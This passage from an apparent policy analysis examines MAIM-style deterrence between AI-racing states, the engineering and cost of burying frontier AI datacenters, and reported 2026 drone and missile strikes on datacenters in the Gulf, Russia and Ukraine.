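In general, if the side struck receives v, holding is best while p is below 1/(1 − v). Once v rises above 0, holding is best even for a government certain of being attacked. Protection would probably also reduce the striker's gain. If that gain fell from 2 to 1 while the side struck received −1, the limit on p would rise from 50 to 67 percent.

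Protection works so well in this example because all the danger comes from what a country might lose by waiting. A bomb factory gives a country a reason to strike even a rival that is certain not to attack. Suppose one country is about to gain a decisive lead, so that the other country now values peace at 1 instead of 3. The other country will strike even if it is sure that it will not be attacked, because striking is worth 2 and holding is worth 1.

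Strong protection around the leader's site might reduce the value of striking to 0, and the weaker country would then hold. But if it expected domination to be as bad as −2, it would attack the protected site anyway. Exposure could be useful because a leader who foresees an attack might abandon the project, which would make peace worth 3 to both countries again, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are counting on this.

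Protecting only one country can make an attack less likely or more likely. With the original payoffs, the protected country has little to fear and holds off attacking, which should reassure its rival. If protection also lets it attack without risk, and it values dominance at 4, it will prefer attacking to peace. McNamara saw the same danger in city defenses.

### Where MAIM departs from MAD

These payoffs depend on whether a strike works and whether the victim can answer it. Wildeford and Delaney (April 2025) list seven properties that made MAD effective, including retaliatory forces that would very probably survive a first strike and get through the attacker's defenses. They consider both doubtful under MAIM. Nobody knows whether future AI-enabled attacks could break through a country's defenses and leave it unable to respond. Sabotage might also fail, since the owner could rebuild a wrecked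 datacenter or move the training run to another one. A determined military project might move to hardened sites that hackers and missiles could not easily reach.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM as a form of retaliation, but MAIM relies on preemption. They say governments would disrupt a superintelligence project as soon as they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They add that MAD has worked even though its assumptions have often not fully held.

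Their reply deals better with whether the means of sabotage must survive an attack than with whether the sabotage would work. A submarine has to survive because its owner plans to fire second. A government that sabotages a training run acts first, so its hackers and missiles don't need to survive an attack, but the sabotage does have to work. An enemy that destroys most of a nuclear arsenal must still fear the few remaining warheads, because each could destroy a city. By contrast, sabotage that only partly works damages the rival's project and leaves the rival with a grievance.

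A saboteur must also consider retaliation, because an attack on a datacenter leaves the victim's nuclear forces intact. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to show that a threat can deter without a precise red line. If so, the same warnings could deter a Chinese attack on an American datacenter.

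*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the effect of retaliation in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the loss from acting. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify a strike with a 90 percent chance of success. At 50 percent it must be worth 1,020, and at 10 percent, 9,100. Hardened silos deter a strike by lowering π.

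The paper finds no such brake in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. A country that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe gives it no more reason to wait. MAIM can be seen as an attempt to add the missing penalty. But the formula does not fit an attack on a datacenter well. In the nuclear case, a successful strike also prevents retaliation, whereas a strike on a datacenter could succeed completely and leave every enemy missile ready to launch. Armoring the datacenter therefore changes the attacker's chance of success but not the victim's ability to retaliate.

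Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat was credible. As Mazarr later summarized their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja need much less, because they want to stop one dangerous project at a time. They would be right to ignore most datacenters if such a project needed one enormous site and rivals could identify it. The more a project can spread out or hide, the closer stopping it comes to the task that RAND's analysts consider impossible.

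Rehman and colleagues also feared that MAIM would make governments watch each other with near paranoia. A country that reached superintelligence might be able to block an attack, so its rivals would feel pressure to act early on doubtful evidence. They called the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts MAD by making readiness to strike first a standing policy.

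This describes the danger well, but it assumes governments would otherwise leave each other's projects alone. Mazarr expects them to, because he thinks that no sudden leap is coming and that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual too. Hendrycks and Khoja do not, because they trace the danger to the race itself.

### Does sabotage cost more than giving up?

A threat deters only if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than complying. Rehman and colleagues therefore object that a government loses its project whether or not it complies, and a rough calculation shows when this objection matters.

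Suppose success is worth 100 to a government, the attempt costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage has a probability q of stopping the project, continuing is worth 100(1 − q) − 10, so giving up is better only if q is above 90 percent. If successful sabotage also causes other losses worth 100, such as damage to the power grid, continuing is worth 90 − 200q, and giving up is better once q is above 45 percent.

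David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, doubts that sabotage would come near the higher figure. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved version of the model if someone corrupts a run. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Datacenters contain varied equipment under different operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread. He expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it.

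Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play out an AI race. American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the games could only test sabotage as their designers had imagined it.

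Delay might be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope to gain some years in which governments can negotiate. Abecassis also accepts that cautious leaders might give up well before sabotage became nearly certain to succeed, because they would fear losing a huge investment or starting a war by accident. But he thinks a government that saw superintelligence as a matter of survival would accept the delay and carry on. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten targets outside the AI project, which would be deterrence by punishment and carry a higher risk that the conflict would spread.

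Protection makes this shift more likely. Suppose burying a datacenter reduces the chance of successful sabotage from 95 to 70 percent. Without any other penalty, the value of pressing on rises from −5 to 20, so the government no longer has a reason to stop. With the additional losses, the value rises from −100 to −50, so the government still does better by giving up. A government that can no longer reach its rival's datacenter may therefore start threatening the rival's power grid or ports.

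*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related concern. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would lose its mildest options and depend on missiles alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation."

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. These are one analyst's judgments, and they would change if datacenters were better protected. One of his reasons for thinking the United States might not back down is that it could continue in underground datacenters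 or split its training among many sites.

### Three tests for protective measures

Since one building can play several roles, it makes more sense to judge a protective measure by its effects than by an analogy.

In the two-player example, the temptation to strike now fell when protection reduced what each side could lose by waiting. A measure that protects only one side may not have that effect, and one that stops hackers may leave missiles as the only way to attack. A rival may also want to attack before builders finish the work.

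Nitze's comparison of costs can help determine whether protection speeds the race, with layers of protection in place of interceptors. Protection also affects the pace of AI research, but it is uncertain whether it would speed research or slow it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to take money and time from research. In the exercises that Abecassis describes, though, sabotage slowed both programs, so blocking it would let them go faster. *Against racing to AGI* gives this mutual slowdown as the reason MAIM should not count as racing.

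*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. A measure that takes either ability away from one side could help the other to pull ahead unchallenged. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, which would keep the gap small. Protecting model weights from theft could therefore do more to make one-sided dominance possible than putting datacenters underground.

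People will disagree about whether dominance by a particular country would be bad. Delaney lists hardened datacenters and distributed training as policies for those who would rather see the United States race ahead than submit to MAIM, and remote sites and less than the strongest cybersecurity for those who prefer MAIM. Either group can still ask who could build a given form of protection, and how soon. If both countries could finish bunkers in the same year, the balance between them would stay much the same, but if only one could afford them, the other would have to decide what to do before they were finished.

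## What would it take to build a frontier datacenter underground?

A rival has reason to worry about bunkers only if someone can build one large enough for a frontier datacenter. Engineers have kept computers underground for decades, and the digging is familiar work. Removing the heat is harder, because a site that draws a gigawatt of electricity turns nearly all of it into heat.

### Excavation and cover

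Builders can dig a pit, put up the halls inside it and cover them with concrete and soil. This is simpler than tunneling, but it usually leaves only a few meters of cover. If the site has sound rock, they can instead tunnel into it and leave tens or hundreds of meters overhead. Trucks can drive into a mountain through a level tunnel, but under flat ground everything has to go down a ramp or a shaft.

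Housing a gigawatt of computing hardware underground would take roughly 10 kilometers of tunnel 20 meters wide and 10 meters high. At about 100 kilowatts per rack, the hardware needs 10,000 racks, which fill 50,000 square meters if each takes 5 square meters, including its share of the aisles. If transformers, batteries, pumps and corridors need another 150,000 square meters, the total is 200,000. Digging the tunnels would produce 2 million cubic meters of rock, or more than 5 million tonnes. Large underground mines bring up that much in a year, though they have usually spent years opening the tunnels first.

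Groundwater complicates shallower sites. Matvei Smirnov, a structural engineer at Tver State Technical University in Russia, told the news agency TASS that water pressure can make a buried structure float and break its seals, according to RIAMO's *Уязвимое охлаждение* ("Vulnerable cooling"). At 10 meters below the water table, water pushes up on each square meter of floor with about 10 tonnes of force, equal to the weight of concrete 4 meters thick. Smirnov added that salt, damp and temperature changes gradually wear down the concrete.

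How much cover a datacenter needs depends on the weapon. Anton Averyanov, who runs the Russian technology group ST IT, told Kommersant in *Дата-центры переводят в защищенный режим* (2026) ("Datacenters are switching to protected mode") that burial would probably stop light drones, but drones with heavier charges could break through the soil. A great power also has bombs built to penetrate rock, such as those the United States dropped on Iran's buried enrichment plant in 2025. Several meters of soil and concrete would give little protection against them, so a builder who fears a great power has to tunnel.

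### Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, so a site that sheds all its heat this way must evaporate

1,000,000,000 / 2,400,000 ≈ 420 kilograms of water a second.

That is about 36,000 cubic meters a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. Cooling towers also have to drain some water to keep minerals from building up, which might add another third. The vapor has to go into the open air, so the towers and at least some of the pipes and pumps that supply them must be on the surface.

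Builders could save the water by using air alone, but carrying away a gigawatt would take about 55,000 cubic meters of air every second if the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius. At 10 meters a second, that air would need openings with a combined area of 5,500 square meters, about three-quarters of a soccer field. It makes more sense to pump warm water to the surface and cool it there. With a 10-degree difference between the water going up and the water coming back, 24 cubic meters a second would be enough, and that could flow through two pipes, one in each direction, each a little over 3 meters wide. This keeps the holes in the rock fairly small but leaves the coolers outside.

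The surrounding rock would carry away little of the heat, because rock conducts heat slowly. If the rock gets one degree cooler with each meter from the tunnel, each square meter of tunnel surface loses about 2.5 watts. The 10 kilometers of tunnel in the example have about 600,000 square meters of surface, so they would lose 1.5 of the 1,000 megawatts this way. Kommersant reported that some people in the industry expect underground halls to be easier to cool, which may be true of small ones.

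An underground reservoir could absorb the heat for a while. If the water can warm by 20°C, a gigawatt site uses 43,000 cubic meters an hour, or about a million a day, so storing enough for one day would require excavating 50% more rock than the halls alone. A cold, deep lake or a fjord is better, because the intakes and outlets can lie underwater, where they are harder to find and hit. Norway's Lefdal datacenter, in a former mine, uses fjord water. Few places have deep cold water, sound rock and a gigawatt of spare electricity.

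Smirnov therefore argues that burial shifts the threat to the cooling equipment outside rather than removing it, and that losing this equipment would stop the servers at once. He recommends duplicate cooling and power systems and widely separated cable routes. His argument is sound, but the owner could replace wrecked coolers and keep the chips, which cost far more. Burial could turn the loss of a site into an outage of weeks or months.

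### Power, upkeep and growth

According to HeadTopics' *AI Data Center ใต้ดินไทย* ("Underground AI datacenter in Thailand"), Methangkorn Charoensuk of King Mongkut's Institute of Technology Ladkrabang in Bangkok estimates that a 1,000-megawatt underground site would need another 200 megawatts for cooling and electrical losses. Charoensuk calculates that an efficient gas plant supplying the total would burn 1.44 to 1.57 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year, but Charoensuk's assumptions of 55 to 60 percent efficiency and 50 megajoules per kilogram of fuel give 1.26 to 1.38 million tonnes. Either way, the site would need a steady supply of fuel from outside, and its turbines would need air intakes and exhaust stacks.

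Running for a day without outside power takes 28.8 gigawatt-hours. Diesel generators at 40 percent efficiency would burn about 7 million liters of fuel to produce it, or three Olympic pools. A builder could easily bury a day's fuel, but a month's would fill nearly 90 pools. A buried site could get through a short interruption but would struggle with a long campaign against its power supply.

The largest sites depend on power equipment that nobody is proposing to bury. Meta plans seven gas plants, three large battery installations and more output from the Waterford 3 nuclear plant for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI pożera Amerykę. Gigantyczne centra danych potrzebują już własnych elektrowni* ("AI is devouring America"). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists power plants among the targets that rivals might attack.

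Day-to-day upkeep is less of an obstacle. Owners replace AI chips every few years, and BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* puts the price of a new Nvidia Vera Rubin rack at up to $9 million. Replacing 10,000 racks over a year means moving about 27 a day. Trucks could do that through a road tunnel, but a mine hoist might not be able to. New racks also tend to draw more power than old ones, so a hall built with spare cable and cooling capacity could hold much more computing power later.

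An underground datacenter is harder to expand than one on the surface. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that enlarging one would be prohibitively difficult if a project came to need ten times as many chips. A company can add buildings to a surface campus while the existing ones keep running, but underground it would have to cut spare tunnels in advance or blast new ones next to working machines.

Longer construction would make it harder for an underground site to compete on size. If the largest site's power capacity keeps doubling every ten months, a site that takes two years longer to build will need more than five times the capacity it would have needed without the delay to match the largest site when it opens. A four-year delay raises that to about 28 times. This makes burial unattractive to a leading company, but delay would matter much less if growth slowed, or to a government that wanted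 a protected site for military work and did not need the biggest one.

### Why the estimates disagree

Three published estimates of what burial adds differ widely:

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A deep site for the world's largest AI cluster | Total spending of several hundred billion dollars | Three to five times as long as a standard site |
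| Larry Hall, bunker seller | An underground shell, usually small | About twice the price per square foot | More than three years, against one and a half to three |
| Denis Patrikeev, iKS-Consulting | A Russian site compared with a surface one of similar power and reliability | 30 to 40 percent more | Not given |

Hall owns Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells space in bunkers, so he has a commercial reason to make them sound affordable. Jones (2026), in the Semafor article *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reports his price as more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States. A shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before power, cooling or servers. Most of his clients want less than that. The cheapest facility his firm has priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot, which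 suggests that converting an old structure can cost less than half as much as digging a new one.

Hendrycks and colleagues have the opposite incentive, because their theory depends on burial being impractical. They cite no source for their figures and do not state how much power the site would use. Their estimate of several hundred billion dollars also covers the whole project, including the chips. BGR puts the full cost of a large AI datacenter at $45 to $55 billion per gigawatt, so a 5-gigawatt campus would cost $225 to $275 billion on the surface. Their total is therefore little help in estimating how much burial would add to the cost.

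Patrikeev, whose consultancy has less at stake, gave his figure in a discussion of Russian projects. ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* ("Rostelecom intends to build datacenters underground for protection from drones") attributes the extra cost to mining work, waterproofing and ventilation. Petr Pavelko, of the equipment company Rental PRO, also lists hoists, underground fire suppression, evacuation systems and longer cable runs, according to Digi24's *Măsuri disperate în Rusia* ("Desperate measures in Russia"). But the sites Russian analysts expect are tiny by frontier standards, and extra costs such as cooling shafts may not grow in proportion to size.

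The project manager Turner & Townsend estimates that a typical 60-megawatt datacenter costs $10.51 per watt to build in Dallas and $15.01 in Silicon Valley, according to UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*. At those prices, a gigawatt site would cost $10.5 to $15 billion to build, excluding chips. Patrikeev's percentages would add $3 to $6 billion, and Hall's extra $1,000 or so per square foot would add about $2 billion for the 200,000 square meters in the example above. Even if burial doubled every construction cost, including those of generators and coolers, which would cost much the same anywhere, it would add at most $15 billion to a total of around $50 billion.

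On these figures, money alone would not stop a rich company or government, but the figures rest on small sites and simple multiplication. Nobody has built a gigawatt datacenter underground, so they can't be checked against a completed project. The time estimates are just as uncertain. Hall's three years might be about right for a small shell with ordinary equipment, but tunneling for a frontier site, with new shafts, pumping stations and a power plant, could easily take longer. Applying "three to five times" to Hall's range for surface sites would give four and a half to fifteen years, while Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the delay as "several additional years."

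The Renaissance System, an American company, is promoting a more optimistic design. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) reports the company's claim that up to 1,000 megawatts of computing hardware could fit underground on 30 acres without grid electricity or municipal water. The company plans to license the design and hopes for its first deals in Virginia in 2027. An off-grid site would still need fuel. Charoensuk says that such claims about safety, performance and savings still need support from detailed designs, tests and a working site.

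### The underground datacenters that exist

Most existing underground datacenters store data or run ordinary business software, and many occupy spaces dug for other purposes. In Korolyov, near Moscow, the Russian hosting company RuVDS uses a Soviet military bunker, decommissioned in the early 1990s, with compartments behind heavy steel doors. ServerNews also lists a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach, Germany, where datacenter operators hosted illegal businesses, and a cloud site that Oracle announced in 2021 and planned to put 50 meters underground in Israel. The Swedish company Bahnhof intends to use a wartime bomb shelter in Gothenburg.

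Operators seldom publish how much power these sites use, but the available figures are far below those of frontier sites. Lefdal's owners have advertised room for about 200 megawatts, which is exceptionally large for an underground datacenter but about a fifth the size of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site. The American company Armada sells prefabricated datacenter modules, the largest of which uses 10 megawatts. Armada and Traysar, which has developed a truck-mounted drilling rig, have teamed up to study burying such modules for the American military, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* ("Traysar and Armada are developing quickly buried AI datacenters for the American military"). A hundred of the largest modules would use as much power as New Carlisle. Hyperion should eventually reach 5,000 megawatts, and a campus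 under construction for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio, could reach 8,000.

Using an old mine could shorten construction. Some limestone and salt mines have enough floor space for a frontier site, and their rock may already have stood for decades without collapsing. The owner would still have to bring in a gigawatt of power and remove a gigawatt of heat.

### Plans made after the 2026 strikes

The drone and missile attacks of 2026 gave governments a practical reason to reconsider burying datacenters. In April, after Iran struck American companies' datacenters in the Gulf, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said such attacks would eventually change how companies design and build datacenters, in ways that differ by region, according to CNews' *Война на Ближнем Востоке заставляет Microsoft создавать бронированные дата-центры* (2026) ("War in the Middle East is making Microsoft create armored datacenters").

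The most relevant case for frontier AI is the 5-gigawatt, 26-square-kilometer AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati and American governments announced in May 2025. Six people familiar with the project have since told Reuters that Emirati officials are revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Reuters via The Straits Times, September 11). They expect the single campus to become a network of sites around the country, with some buildings underground. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the country is flat desert, so those sites would probably be in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah, in the north and northeast.

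The $30 billion first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead on its original site with some changes to protect it from air attack, so the Emirati plan would not put a gigawatt cluster in a bunker. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and deadlines.

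Russia began planning to put datacenters underground after Ukrainian drones hit several of them in October 2026. That month the digital ministry issued recommendations that sort datacenters into three categories by importance. *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026) ("Proposal to hide strategic Russian datacenters underground") reports that the ministry prefers bunkers or other underground structures only for strategic sites, and accepts solid surface buildings for regionally important ones and ordinary buildings for companies' own datacenters. The ministry defines a strategic site as one whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. It also recommends that owners of existing sites make them harder to see from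 the air and add layers of defense.

On November 12 the minister, Maksut Shadayev, went further. "It's clear that we need to dig in," he told an industry forum, according to Prime's *Минцифры заинтересовано в том, чтобы ЦОДы уходили под землю, заявил Шадаев* (2026) ("The digital ministry wants datacenters to go underground, Shadayev said"). He said he would rather see companies move underground than abroad. Kommersant's *Минцифры предпочтет, чтобы дата-центры «уходили под землю», а не за границу* ("The digital ministry would prefer datacenters to 'go underground' and not abroad") reports that the ministry plans to prepare support for regional datacenters by the end of the year, possibly including cheap loans. Companies also have an alternative to burial, because a presidential decree issued that month lets them temporarily use foreign computing capacity with the security service's approval.

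The state-controlled telecom company Rostelecom proposes to keep backup copies elsewhere, spread computing among distant sites and bury the facilities that need the most protection. It is negotiating with the mining company Nornickel over an underground datacenter. The governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, has suggested placing datacenters in abandoned open pits 300 meters deep, where he expects construction to be cheap. An open pit might shelter buildings from low-flying drones, but without a roof it can't replace rock cover.

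Artem Semenikhin, an independent analyst cited by Digi24, expects Russia to build five to ten underground datacenters of 5 to 10 megawatts each by 2031 if the attacks do not get worse. At the upper end, they would total 100 megawatts, about a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity. Such sites could keep government services and banks running, but they could not support a frontier training run.

### Does burial upset the balance?

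Burial looks worthwhile for some owners as protection against drones. A gigawatt site holds roughly $37 billion of chips and other equipment, on top of its construction cost. If burial costs an extra $3 to $6 billion and reliably saves that equipment, it pays for itself when an unburied site would have more than about an 8 to 16 percent chance of losing it all over the site's life. An owner in Abu Dhabi might reasonably fear a risk that high, but an owner in Wisconsin probably would not. Counting the working time lost after an attack would raise the value of burial, while counting the years that burial adds to construction would reduce it.

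Shallow burial should do little harm to deterrence between the United States and China. Neither would depend on light drones to stop the other's superintelligence project, and both would keep weapons that could penetrate a few meters of cover. It could even make a crisis safer, because a small country or terrorist group would be less able to wreck a site in an attack that the victim might blame on its main rival.

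Deep tunnels, by contrast, could protect the chips from most of a great power's conventional weapons, though a strike on the coolers or power supply would still interrupt a training run. If both countries protected their chips this way, each would have less to lose by waiting and so less temptation to strike first. But a government that wanted to stop a project permanently would have to keep attacking the surface equipment as the owner repaired it, or threaten something more valuable. It might prefer to act before the tunnels were finished, and the builders would struggle to hide the millions of tonnes of rock excavated over years of digging.

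Deep burial also does badly on Nitze's comparison of costs. The builder spends billions of dollars protecting the chips, and the attacker can aim weapons it already owns at the coolers, which are much cheaper to hit. The builder can add spare coolers and scatter them, or build beside a deep lake, but each addition takes money and time. Until builders solve the heat problem, a great power can still interrupt work at a buried frontier site. Burial doesn't make the site any harder for hackers and insiders to reach.

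This judgment might not hold for smaller sites, such as Huawei's at Horinger, which are easier to bury. A country that is behind in AI might therefore find it easier to protect what it has. A project that needed only tens of megawatts could already fit in a converted bunker and would give off much less heat for satellites to find. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous research to that level, a government could protect a project underground within a few years and at modest cost.

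## Can air defenses protect datacenters?

Even a buried frontier datacenter has its coolers and power lines in the open, and most owners will keep building at ground level. Protecting anything on the surface requires stopping weapons before they arrive. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked datacenters in countries with working air defenses, and those attacks give some evidence of how well such defenses work.

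### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS groups its datacenters into availability zones of one or more buildings, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. The drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which advises datacenter operators, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud company. Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

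Besides causing blast damage, the strikes cut the power and triggered fire-suppression systems, whose water ruined more equipment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move their work to other countries. Most had done so by April, when disruption in a second zone made the whole Bahrain region unavailable.

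In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had left in Bahrain or had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. It said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup arrangements could handle (Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Customers with copies abroad rebuilt their services there, but others lost data permanently (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS was still replacing Emirati equipment that month and gave no completion date. It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

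On July 21, during another round of fighting, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell's *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported that nobody could independently verify this at the time. Exame's *Irã diz ter destruído o principal centro de dados da Amazon* (2026) ("Iran says it destroyed Amazon's main datacenter") reported that the Guard also claimed to have attacked American air defenses and radars in Bahrain. An attacker has reason to hit air defenses first.

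In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that Iran makes such threats to deter another war by making Gulf governments and American companies fear for their investments (The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*). This treats datacenters as hostages, but the companies and Gulf governments that would lose them can only ask Washington for restraint. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had already named American technology companies as legitimate targets in March, and the United States still resumed its attacks in July.

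### Russia and Ukraine

Russia struck a series of datacenters and telecom sites in Kyiv in September. CNews lists sites of De Novo, New-Telco, United DC and Vodafone among those hit. The Russian defense ministry says that Ukrainian forces used the sites for communications or to process intelligence. An attack on September 23 destroyed the datacenter of MiroHost, a hosting company. According to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* ("Our digital life depends more and more on datacenters") (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the attack affected only about one in 20 customers, because MiroHost had already reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

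Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, often called Russia's Google. On the night of October 7 to 8, drones started a fire at Yandex's datacenter in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and the company shut the site down. On October 9 a strike disabled several modules of its Kaluga datacenter, as Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) reported. That site uses 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. A third attack two days later shut down the Vladimir site completely.

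Ukraine has hit three of Yandex's six Russian datacenters, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). More than 80 of the company's cloud services had problems after the third strike (UA.News, *Three Data Centers in One Week*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was responding "in mirror-like fashion" (Cybernews, *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline*, 2026). Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure important to Russian businesses for months, but it had not included datacenters in that campaign before these strikes (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026).

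Yandex restored its services much faster than it could replace its equipment. By October 30 the company said the main functions of every service were working again, according to iXBT's *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026) ("After attacks on its datacenters, Yandex restored all services"). Russia's digital ministry had helped it find backup sites. But an industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that new equipment could take up to six months to arrive (The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones could take* (2026)).

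The fate of Yandex's AI hardware is less clear. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers on which the company trains AI models. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), relaying an investigation by the science outlet T-invariant, reports that all three stopped indefinitely. Their cooling system reportedly drew in soot with the outside air, causing widespread short circuits, and cleaning the servers could take half a year. A Ukrainian outlet has reason to stress the damage, and Cybernews found it unclear whether the machines at Sasovo were damaged at all. But they run on Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations agrees Russia could not easily replace.

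The attacks continued. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) also names sites connected with Sberbank, the social media company VK and the federal tax service. Sberbank said its systems kept working normally. President Putin ordered private datacenters to reserve a tenth of their capacity for the government, which can claim it at 24 hours' notice. On December 2, Russian drones hit a datacenter in Dnipro, and the extent of the damage was unknown when CNews reported the strike.

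These exchanges are evidence against the simple view that governments will hold back from attacking datacenters when their own are exposed. Russia bombed Ukraine's datacenters while its own were within reach of Ukrainian drones, and it did so again after the strikes on Yandex. But the two countries had been at war for more than four years, with much more at stake than datacenters. The attackers were also not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Most of the sites ran ordinary cloud services, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have little effect on the global AI race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China.

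The attackers also may not have known what the datacenters were used for. Iran's Fars News Agency said the purpose of the Bahrain strike was to find out how such centers supported enemy forces. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. The 2026 strikes are good evidence of what drones do to a datacenter and how long repairs take, but much weaker evidence of how the United States or China would react if the other sabotaged an AI project in peacetime.

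### Large, fixed and easily disabled

The Council on Foreign Relations says datacenters are vulnerable because they are large, they cannot move, and their systems depend on one another. An air force that expects an attack can fly its bombers to another country, whereas a datacenter's owner can move data and software but not the chips.

A site's size matters most for short-range defenses. Suppose a gun can hit drones up to 4 kilometers away. If OpenAI's 3.5-square-kilometer campus at Abilene were square, a gun in the middle would be 1.3 kilometers from each corner and could start firing when a drone approaching a corner was still 2.7 kilometers outside. A drone flying at 185 kilometers an hour takes 52 seconds to cover that distance. At the planned 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi, the corners would be 3.6 kilometers from the middle, which leaves 8 seconds. The defender would have to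 ring such a site with guns, even if attackers usually came from one direction.

A drone can also stop the chips without hitting them, by wrecking the coolers or starting a fire that sends smoke and water into halls the explosion didn't reach. The near miss in Bahrain did enough damage to close a zone. Defenders therefore have to bring drones down well short of the buildings, because falling wreckage and burning fuel can still damage the site.

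Owners can reduce this damage without shooting anything down. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that owners can put screens around generators and ventilation units, and hang nets or covers that make reconnaissance harder. They could also divide halls with fire walls and set the air intakes to close when smoke appears. Steel mesh can stop a small drone or set off its warhead a few meters early, but it won't stop a missile.

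### How layered defense works

Defenders combine weapons because each works best against certain targets, and because a second layer can catch what the first misses. If an outer layer stops 70 percent of the attackers and an inner layer stops 80 percent of the rest, 6 percent get through.

Warning time differs greatly among weapons. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying aircraft from radars on the ground, and engineers estimate the distance at which a target comes into view as

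d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

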